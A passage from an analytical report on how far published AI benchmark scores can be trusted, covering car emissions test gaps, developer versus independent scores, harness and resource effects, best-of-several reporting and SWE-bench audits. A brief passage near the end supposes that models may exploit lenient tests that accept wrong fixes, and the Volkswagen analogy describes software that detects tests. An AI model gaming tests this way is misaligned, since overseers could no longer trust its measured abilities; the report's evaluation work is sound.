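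A common test with fixed rules doesn't guarantee realistic results either. For many years, the European Union tested new cars' fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a standard procedure last amended in the 1990s. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study from the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with real-world data on about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than their official figures. By 2017, the gap had grown to 39%. Fuel consumption rises with emissions, so by then drivers were also spending about €400 a year more on fuel than they expected.

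Official figures were especially misleading for buyers who compared new cars with old ones. Between 2001 and 2017, average official emissions fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. The researchers' estimate of real emissions fell by only 10%, from 182 to 163, so about two-thirds of the official reduction appeared only in laboratory tests.

Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the widening gap to carmakers tuning their cars to the test and exploiting its loopholes. For example, manufacturers supplied the driving resistance figures that laboratories used in their simulations, and independent testers measured higher resistance. Laboratories also tested cars with the air conditioning off. The gap often jumped when a carmaker redesigned a model.

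Many of the real-world figures came from drivers who volunteered their fuel records and may not be typical. But a German survey designed to represent the whole population gave similar results, and the gap grew in all 15 data sources. It stopped growing after 2015, possibly because carmakers had met that year's emissions target or had run out of loopholes.

Likewise, a standard harness for AI benchmarks wouldn't stop developers from tuning their models to the test. The car figures also suggest that readers shouldn't keep applying the same discount to a benchmark. A buyer who learned in 2001 to add 8% to official fuel consumption figures would have been badly wrong by 2017.

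In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. An independent laboratory that repeated the test would have confirmed the results. Researchers noticed the problem by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Rerunning an AI benchmark has the same weakness if a model scores well for reasons that don't carry over to other work, such as having been trained on the answers. An outsider would then learn more by giving the model new tasks of the same kind.

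Car researchers had a great advantage because drivers buy fuel by the litre and can record how far it takes them. Companies that use AI to write software have no equally simple measure of how much useful work they get from it. The old European car test also lasted for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months, before its customers have enough experience to judge the launch scores.

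## Developers' scores compared with independent scores on the same test

The most direct way to check developers' scores is to compare them with independent scores for the same models on the same benchmarks. If developers inflate their scores or test under unusually favourable conditions, their scores should be higher on average. Two studies have made this comparison, with different headline results. Epoch AI found no significant difference for any of eight leading models, while a larger study found that developers' scores were 5 points higher on average.

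### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI chose one model per developer, the best it had tested itself, and compared its own GPQA Diamond score with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
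| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the difference divided by the standard error. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but all eight are between -1 and 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers raise their scores by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

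This test could only have detected large exaggerations. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a gap has to reach 4.9 points to be statistically significant, so a developer could add 3 points to every score without being detected.

Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. The eight differences average +0.7 points with a standard error of about 1, so the average bias could plausibly be from −1.2 to +2.5 points. But the Mistral pair doesn't really belong in the table, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for that model and Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven differences average +1.1 points, and the developer's score is the higher one in six of them.

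Even the pooled calculation probably overstates the uncertainty. Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as you would expect from a test with only 198 questions. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so a set that happens to be easy or hard for a model moves both scores together and mostly cancels out of the difference. The seven differences have a standard deviation of only 1 point, which gives their average a standard error of 0.4 points and a 95% range of 0.2 to 2.1 points. That suggests a real bias of about one point, though seven models are too few to be sure. A bias that small matters only when ranking models that are nearly tied.

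Epoch AI's table covers only one model per developer, so it leaves out at least one much larger gap. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI thinks different test settings caused the gap but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

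More recent scores on GPQA Diamond agree more closely. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra was within half a point of Artificial Analysis's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published scores for several models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Four of those models also appear in the launch table from Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2. The table is on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page. Z.ai's figures are 0.2 points below CAISI's for GLM-5.2, 0.3 below for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 below for GPT-5.5 and 2.7 above for Claude Opus 4.8. On average, Z.ai's figures are 0.1 points higher.

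Some of this agreement, however, arises because testers use known scores to check their own setups. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond on GLM-5.2 partly to confirm that it had set the model up correctly, and it treated a match with Z.ai's score as confirmation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar practice, in which testers of open models experiment with different hosting services and try to replicate known scores. Testers will look for a bug if their score is low, but have no reason to if it matches the developer's. This is sensible because bugs are common, but it makes independent testers less likely to notice a modestly inflated score.

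### 194 pairs from three databases

The larger study, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), covers many more models and benchmarks, but its pairs of scores are much less carefully matched. The study, a project for the SPAR research fellowship, combined three databases. Artificial Analysis supplied independent scores, the website LLM Stats supplied scores that developers had announced, and Epoch AI supplied some of each. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores of both kinds.

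According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the databases often list the same model under different names, so Donahue had a language model group the names. If the language model was less than 85% confident in a match, it repeated the task three times, and Donahue accepted the match automatically only if all three answers agreed. Donahue matched benchmarks the same way, to avoid comparing, for example, a score on the 2024 edition of a mathematics contest with one on the 2025 edition. Donahue then sorted the pairs of scores into three tiers. In a Gold pair, the model, benchmark and test method all match. In a Silver pair, one of the three is uncertain. In a Bronze pair, the test methods are known to differ.

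Developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than independent scores, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55, according to the project's front page from SPAR. With 194 pairs, that interval implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is more than chance alone would usually produce on tests of ordinary size. In many pairs, the two sides probably tested under different conditions, or the matching process paired different versions of a model. If a developer ran its model at maximum reasoning effort and the independent tester ran it at medium, the difference would count as over-reporting in the study. A breakdown by tier would show how much of the 5-point gap remains when the methods match, but Donahue's summary doesn't include one.

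The project's own pages also disagree about the size of the bias. The methodology page gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis, and calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias. But 0.2 points is far below the average of 5.0. It might be close to the median if most pairs of scores nearly agree and a minority have very large gaps, and SPAR does describe the distribution as skewed in that direction. If most gaps were near 5 points, it would make sense for a buyer to take 5 points off every developer-reported score, but if a few huge gaps produce the average, that correction would be wrong for nearly all of them.

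Donahue's audit of the study lists 27 methodological problems. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning models when choosing which version to compare, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and an arbitrary cutoff for outliers. The study is decent evidence that gaps tend to favour the developer, but the figure of 5.0 is too unreliable to use as a standard discount.

Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The p-value is 0.29 on one page and 0.13 on another, neither close to significance. But the gaps vary so much that the study could easily miss a 3-point difference between the two countries, even if half the pairs came from each. The study doesn't support the idea that Chinese developers' scores are especially unreliable, but it also doesn't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

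### Why both studies could be right

The choice of harness barely affects scores on GPQA Diamond, but it can change the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 29.8 points, as *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports. A developer that builds a harness to suit its model will usually get a higher score than an outsider who uses one standard harness for every model, even if both report their results accurately. A study of many benchmarks could therefore find a sizeable average gap between developers' scores and independent ones, even if the two are close on GPQA Diamond.

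Scores can differ widely even on simple question tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public benchmark results and found scores from three organisations for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They ranged from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). LLM Stats collects developers' own figures, so the developer's score seems to be the lower one. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in the version of the test or model than from a developer understating its score by 14 points.

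An independent score that is too low can also cause a gap. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting services and found that some services returned errors, cut answers short or timed out. In that experiment, it counted replies lost to these problems as wrong answers, though it normally fixes such problems before publishing a score. The services were noticeably worse at running a newer model than an established one. Independent testers are under the most pressure to publish when a model is new, so their early scores may be the least reliable.

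Even an independent tester's regular harness can lower a model's score. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified and raised its token limits, and models' scores improved significantly. Someone who compared developers' scores with Epoch AI's a month earlier could have blamed the developers for a gap that came partly from Epoch AI's software. Donahue's term "over-reporting" implies that the independent score is correct, which is not always true.

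### Coding and computer use

Good matched pairs of developer and independent scores are harder to find for agentic tests, where the developer's choices affect the score most. One of the best is for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified. *Vibe Coding* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 88.6%, and CAISI measured 87.1% with a standard error of 1.5 points. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. The 1.5-point gap is therefore not evidence that Anthropic inflated its score.

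The gap is much larger on SWE-Bench Pro, but the scores are for different models. The highest developer-reported score in *Vibe Coding* is 80.0%, for Claude Fable 5, while the best results from Scale AI, the company that made the test, were about 59% to 61%. Scale AI had not yet tested the newest models, so some or all of the 20-point difference could be real progress.

OpenSWE-32B, an openly available coding model, is a clearer case of a score that could not be reproduced. Its creators reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports 44.0% for the downloaded model, run with the creators' temperature, memory limit and step limit and a harness configuration they had supplied. This test covered only 100 of the 500 tasks, but if those were chosen at random, the choice would typically shift the score by only about 4 points. The paper could not fully explain the rest of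 the gap and left the model out of its main comparison. The creators may well have obtained 62.4%, but a customer who followed the same instructions might not.

The developer and the independent tester also have to test the same version of a model for their scores to be comparable. OpenAI announced a high FrontierMath score for its o3 model months before release, and Epoch AI measured a much lower score on the version that customers received.

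There is even less evidence on computer use. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified itself, but takes its OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 scores from outside leaderboards. The published scores often measure different things. For example, OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra gives partial credit, while the scores Epoch AI charts count only fully completed tasks. Buyers therefore have little basis for estimating how far developers' computer-use scores exceed independent ones.

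### How many scores have an independent counterpart

Few published scores can be compared with another party's score for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and in 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. Only 180 combinations, about one in 280, had results from both the developer and an outsider.

This makes checking look rarer than it is for well-known models, because outsiders produced most of the results and often tested models whose developers had reported nothing. The collection covers 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Developers had reported scores for only 18 of them, and 12 of those also had an independent score. The collection is also incomplete. For GPT-5, it has 27 results from OpenAI and 186 from others, but it lists FrontierMath as reported only by OpenAI, although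 Epoch AI runs that test itself.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and found matching scores from Artificial Analysis for 824 of them, or 15%, all on 13 benchmarks. Other organisations will have checked some of the rest, so at least 15% have been checked independently. But those 13 benchmarks account for only about a third of the average model's reported scores, so Artificial Analysis could not have checked the other two-thirds by testing more models on the same benchmarks.

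Developers could fill some of the gap by including outside results in their own documents, but few developers of open models do. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, so an unchecked score can spread from one company's report to another's.

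When several parties do report a result, they often disagree, but Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates. Among the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporting party, 7.2% had scores more than 5 points apart. Among the 181 cases where the researchers could compare several organisations' scores on the same measure, 52% did. The second rate is more relevant, since parties that report different measures can't disagree. Both rates include disagreements between outsiders, so neither measures inflation by developers. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. Faulty matching could explain other cases, since a manual check found that the project's software identified the right benchmark only 77% of the time.

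Developers' documentation makes disagreements hard to resolve. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as temperature and maximum reply length, for the 180 combinations with results from both sides. The independent entries included 16.6% of this information, and the developers' entries included none. The collection may have missed documents with some of these settings, but a reader who wants to know why two scores differ will usually have to ask the developer.

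### Why two matching scores can both mislead

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks and has memorised the answers to a third of the others from its training data. It will score 80% whether the developer or an outsider tests it, so the two scores will match even though both are 10 points too high. Tuning the model to the style of one test has the same effect. Donahue acknowledges that the study can't detect training on test questions. In February 2026, OpenAI described SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated. The close agreement between Anthropic's and CAISI's scores on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.8 can fix 88% of new software problems, though it is good evidence that Anthropic reported its result fairly.

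Matched pairs can't reveal selective reporting either, and they may make unchecked scores look more reliable than they are. A developer has a strong reason to be careful with its score on GPQA Diamond, because outsiders will rerun the test within days, but less reason to be careful on an obscure or private benchmark.

CAISI's tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 illustrate both limits. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so the result would have counted as a success in a study of matched pairs. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

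| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 46% | 63% |

PortBench is CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had not reported a score on either. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so DeepSeek's poor results on these two were not the reason it picked them.

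DeepSeek may have left out its weaker results, its training may have favoured the kinds of problem that public tests contain, or the American models may be better at these particular tasks. CAISI's comparison can't separate these explanations. It does show that a buyer who reran GPQA Diamond and got DeepSeek's number would have been wrong to conclude that the model was as good as Opus 4.6, which scored 16 points higher on PortBench.

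## How much the developer's choice of test conditions moves a score

Testers have measured how much test conditions affect scores by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness, hosting service, computer memory, instructions or grading. The effects range from under 2 percentage points to about 80. This method is better than comparing a developer's score with an outside tester's, because their tests usually differ in several conditions at once and the comparison can't show which one matters.

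### Two harnesses for the same games

The largest effect is on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on it at six effort settings with each of two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
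| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

During a game, the harness sends the model a series of separate requests. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, and returns it with the next request. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter condenses it.

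With the standard harness, Astra probably had to repeat reasoning it had done a few moves earlier. That would explain why the adapter runs cost less as well as scoring higher. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter cut the amount of text the model processed by 49%. Its runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall. Repeated reasoning might even explain the strangest result in the table, which is that Astra did twice as well with the standard harness at "none" as at "low", since at "none" it had no hidden reasoning to lose between requests.

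The benchmark's scoring rule squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, which probably widens the gap. A model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the typical human would score only 63%.

ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled.

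For many customers, the second question is the right one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI documents these features and any software developer can use them. A company building an agent on Astra would have little reason to discard the model's reasoning after every step. The 99.9% score is a fair description of what a well-built product can do on these games.

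Astra's 99.9% is a bad number for comparing models, though. OpenAI's launch table puts it beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both measured with the standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% with that harness, which is still far ahead. But according to TNW, Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Nvidia may have tuned its harness to these games, whereas OpenAI says its own settings don't target them, so this doesn't prove that the two models are equal. Still, much of the difference between 99.9% and 30.2% could be due to the harness.

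OpenAI's footnote about the changed settings was little help to people who read about the score elsewhere. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

### Harnesses and hosts in coding tests

Most harness effects are smaller than this. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%. Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models.

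Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for measuring what the best systems can do. It warns that a tester who customises the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. A developer can use both approaches in one document. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google (2026) reported Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores with the default harness only, but ran SWE-Bench Pro with an internal version of its own harness, Antigravity. Google disclosed this, but customers can't use the internal version and might get a different result with the public one.

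The message format a tester uses to communicate with a model can also affect its score. Many testers use a common format that works with almost every company's models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its own newer format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, which tests how a model deals with a simulated user. If the developers' own figures are right, an outsider who chooses the common format for convenience will understate what the models can do.

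Many companies host open models, and the choice of host can also affect a score. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it found that errors and cut-off replies lowered some scores. It also found a problem when it reached Amazon's hosting service through an intermediary called OpenRouter. The service didn't receive the correct reasoning effort setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A less careful tester could have published that score as a high-effort result.

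Nearly all of these faults lower independent scores, because a developer normally runs its model on its own servers and knows which format suits the model best.

### Memory and processing power

In early 2026, Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computer systems. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded those amounts, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

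Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. The model scored 6 points higher without limits than with strict ones.

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above three times, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the model could now try approaches that need a lot of memory.

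One task is to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages, and when memory is tightly limited, they run out before writing any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. So even if two developers use identical limits, those limits can favour one AI model's approach over another's.

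Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead under 3 points until the two setups are known to match. It also suspected that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its servers are busier at some hours, but it hadn't measured this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, which outsiders can't easily do.

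The developer's choice of test conditions may move scores less on newer tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models more time, and more memory on a few tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's own score for Opus 5 on this test as 52.3%, against 51.8% on the public leaderboard. For Claude Fable 5, the company's score is 42.0%, lower than the leaderboard's 44.5%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance.

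### Instructions, grading and safeguards

FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, fails any solution that changes a file outside the task's scope, even if the change is helpful. OpenAI ran Astra on it with an added message that told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. OpenAI says the message resembles one that its Codex product already uses, and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Anthropic found that a brevity instruction reduced out-of-scope edits by Fable 5.1 too, but it published the score without one. On the larger version of the test, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, a difference that the instruction could easily account for. A customer who uses Codex still has good grounds to prefer OpenAI's figure, for the same reason as with ARC-AGI-3.

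The format of the test material can affect a score more than the instructions do. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury documents. Databricks, which created the test, gave Fable 5 the pages as images and measured 57.9%. Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text and measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic warns readers about this difference in its system card.

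On tests graded by another AI model, the choice of grader can matter even more. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used a Google model as its grader. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used one of its own. DRACO's creators had found that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. DRACO scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader.

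Testers also have to decide how to treat a run that produces no output. On Toolathlon, a test of office and business tasks, Anthropic reported scores for two of its models about 3 points above those on the public leaderboard. It attributed the gap to runs where the leaderboard's harness produced no output, which the leaderboard counts as failures. Not counting these runs as failures gives a better measure of the model, though counting them may be closer to what users experience when software crashes.

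Internet access can also affect a score. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which sells a coding tool, restricted internet access and hid each project's later history.

Safeguards can change a score as well. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, blocks more requests related to biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Anthropic reports both scores in its summary table, with the Mythos figure in brackets.

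When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, a different Claude model can take over, and the tester has to decide whether to count the result. Vals AI (2026), an independent testing company, measured 85.0% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with these takeovers allowed. The score fell to 79.0% when Vals AI counted every task that needed a takeover as a failure.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test without Astra's usual safeguards. The version on general sale refuses to write such attacks, so the score doesn't reflect what ordinary customers would get. The test without safeguards is the right one for judging how dangerous the model could be, because it shows what someone who stole or jailbroke the model would get.

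### Partial and full credit for using a computer

Computer-use scores are sensitive to details that seem trivial. When OpenAI tested an earlier model on the original OSWorld, it moved the bar of application icons from the left side of the screen to the right, and performance improved slightly. Google DeepMind published its test methods because of this sensitivity to the environment and instructions, according to *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025).

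OSWorld 2.0 also gives developers a choice between a partial score and a strict score. The partial score is the average share of credit a model earns per task, with more weight on the more important or difficult checkpoints. The strict score is the percentage of tasks on which the model passes every checkpoint. *OSWORLD 2.0* grades only the final state of the computer, so a model can earn credit for late steps even if it got earlier ones wrong. If every task had 27 equal checkpoints and a model always missed exactly one, its partial score would be 96% and its strict score zero.

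Partial and strict scoring can rank models differently. In its own tests, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports partial scores of 49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, but strict scores of 13.0% and 18.2%. A developer could honestly publish whichever score suited it. The partial score is better for tracking progress on tasks that no model can finish yet. A customer who wants to leave the computer unattended should look at the strict score, because an expense claim with one wrong figure may have to be done again.

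The settings matter here too. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 49.3% when it could take one action at a time and 54.8% when it could take several. GPT-5.5 did about as well with a limit of 150 steps as with 500. But Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it acted one step at a time, so the lower limit would have cut many of its attempts short. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, Opus 5's partial score rises from 64.9% at medium reasoning effort to 77.7% at maximum.

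In its system card, Anthropic reports a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for Fable 5.1, both averaged over five runs. So on the attempts it didn't complete, Fable 5.1 earned 62% of the credit on average. Anthropic kept some of the benchmark's official settings and changed others.

| Condition | Benchmark authors' published tests | Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | June 2026 release | August 2026 release, plus later fixes by the authors and by Anthropic |
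| Grading scripts | Official | Official, with Anthropic's fixes |
| AI grader, where a task needs one | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Step limit | 500 | 500 |
| Reasoning effort | Highest available for most models | Maximum |

The change of grader probably matters little, because AI grading decided only 11.5% of the total score in the original benchmark. Anthropic also says it corrected the task setup and grading scripts and reported the corrections to the benchmark's authors. Test items contain many errors, and repairing them is a good reason to change a test. But the card doesn't list the corrections or explain each one, so a reader can't check whether any of them made a sound task easier.

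Anthropic reran its older models under the new conditions, which gives some idea of the effect. Opus 5 rose from 70.6% in its own system card to 75.4% in the rerun. The August release by the benchmark's authors doesn't seem to be the cause, since they ran Opus 5 on the offline part of that release with official settings and it scored 70.2%, according to OpenAI's launch table. Most of the 4.8-point rise therefore probably comes from the later fixes. Snorkel's leaderboard has Opus 5 at 77.7%, higher than Anthropic's figure, which is some evidence that Anthropic's version was not unusually lenient, though the two may have used different versions of the tasks.

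These numbers allow a rough comparison between Fable 5.1, which scored 77.9% under Anthropic's conditions, and Astra, which scored 72.6% on the offline tasks. Anthropic's conditions gave Opus 5 a score 5.2 points above the one in OpenAI's table. Taking the same amount off Fable 5.1's score leaves 72.7%, almost the same as Astra's. The correction is crude, since the fixes may have helped one model more than another, and Fable 5.1 got zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened. OpenAI avoided the problem by leaving Fable 5.1's score out of this row, and Anthropic warned that its results are not directly comparable with those from earlier releases.

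### The best of several results

A developer that runs a test several times and reports the highest score will overstate its model's ability, even if it conducts every run honestly. If six effort settings are equally good and their results have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of the six scores will be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average. On GPQA Diamond, where the standard error at a score of 85% is 2.5 points, the overstatement would be 3.2 points.

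In practice the bonus is smaller, because all six runs use the same questions, and picking the best one gains nothing from the error they share. When a share *s* of the error variance is common to all the runs, the formula is:

expected excess of the best of six = 1.27 × standard error × √(1 − s)

If half the variance is common, the 3.2 points shrink to a little over 2.

For agentic coding, researchers have measured the part that varies between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models with two harnesses. A model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points, even with the temperature at zero, its least random setting. Taking 1.5 points as the figure gives these results:

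| Equally good runs | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |

A developer that reports the best of six single runs would therefore appear to score about 2 points higher than an equally good rival that reports an average. If each of the six results were an average of five runs, the advantage would fall below 1 point.

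Developers use different rules to choose which score to report. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives the model's highest score at any effort level. By default, Anthropic averages five trials at maximum effort, which reduces the effect of luck, but for FrontierCode it reported Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, where the model did best. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0 as the best of three runs.

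The highest of several scores may reflect a better setting or just luck. With ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, and a customer who wants the best performance can also choose maximum effort. With the adapter, the six results were almost equal and averaged 98.3%. The highest came from "high" effort, although there is no obvious reason for that setting to beat "max". According to TNW, OpenAI's draft for journalists gave a score of 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, but the published post gave 99.9%.

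## What audits of the tests themselves found

Running a test carefully doesn't fix faults in the test itself, and OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) had promoted it as more reliable than its predecessor. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

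### Correct fixes that fail

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was limiting the scores. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer.

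The tests were too strict in 49 of the 82 tasks. One task, about Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asks for diagrams that show what type of data each variable holds. The hidden tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the original programmer chose but the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails, because the tests crash before they check anything.

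In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the description does not request. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with a function and included tests for all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

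OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were broken, but it audited only tasks that a strong model tended to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied that figure to the whole benchmark. The 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of all 500, though the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

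An audit of failures will also miss most tests that are too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the tests for 28.5% of them accepted a demonstrably wrong fix. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored 14 percentage points higher on such tasks than on well-tested ones that people had rated equally difficult. Some models may be exploiting weak tests, but the same pattern would appear if they were trying to solve the tasks and producing incomplete fixes.

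### Answers from memory

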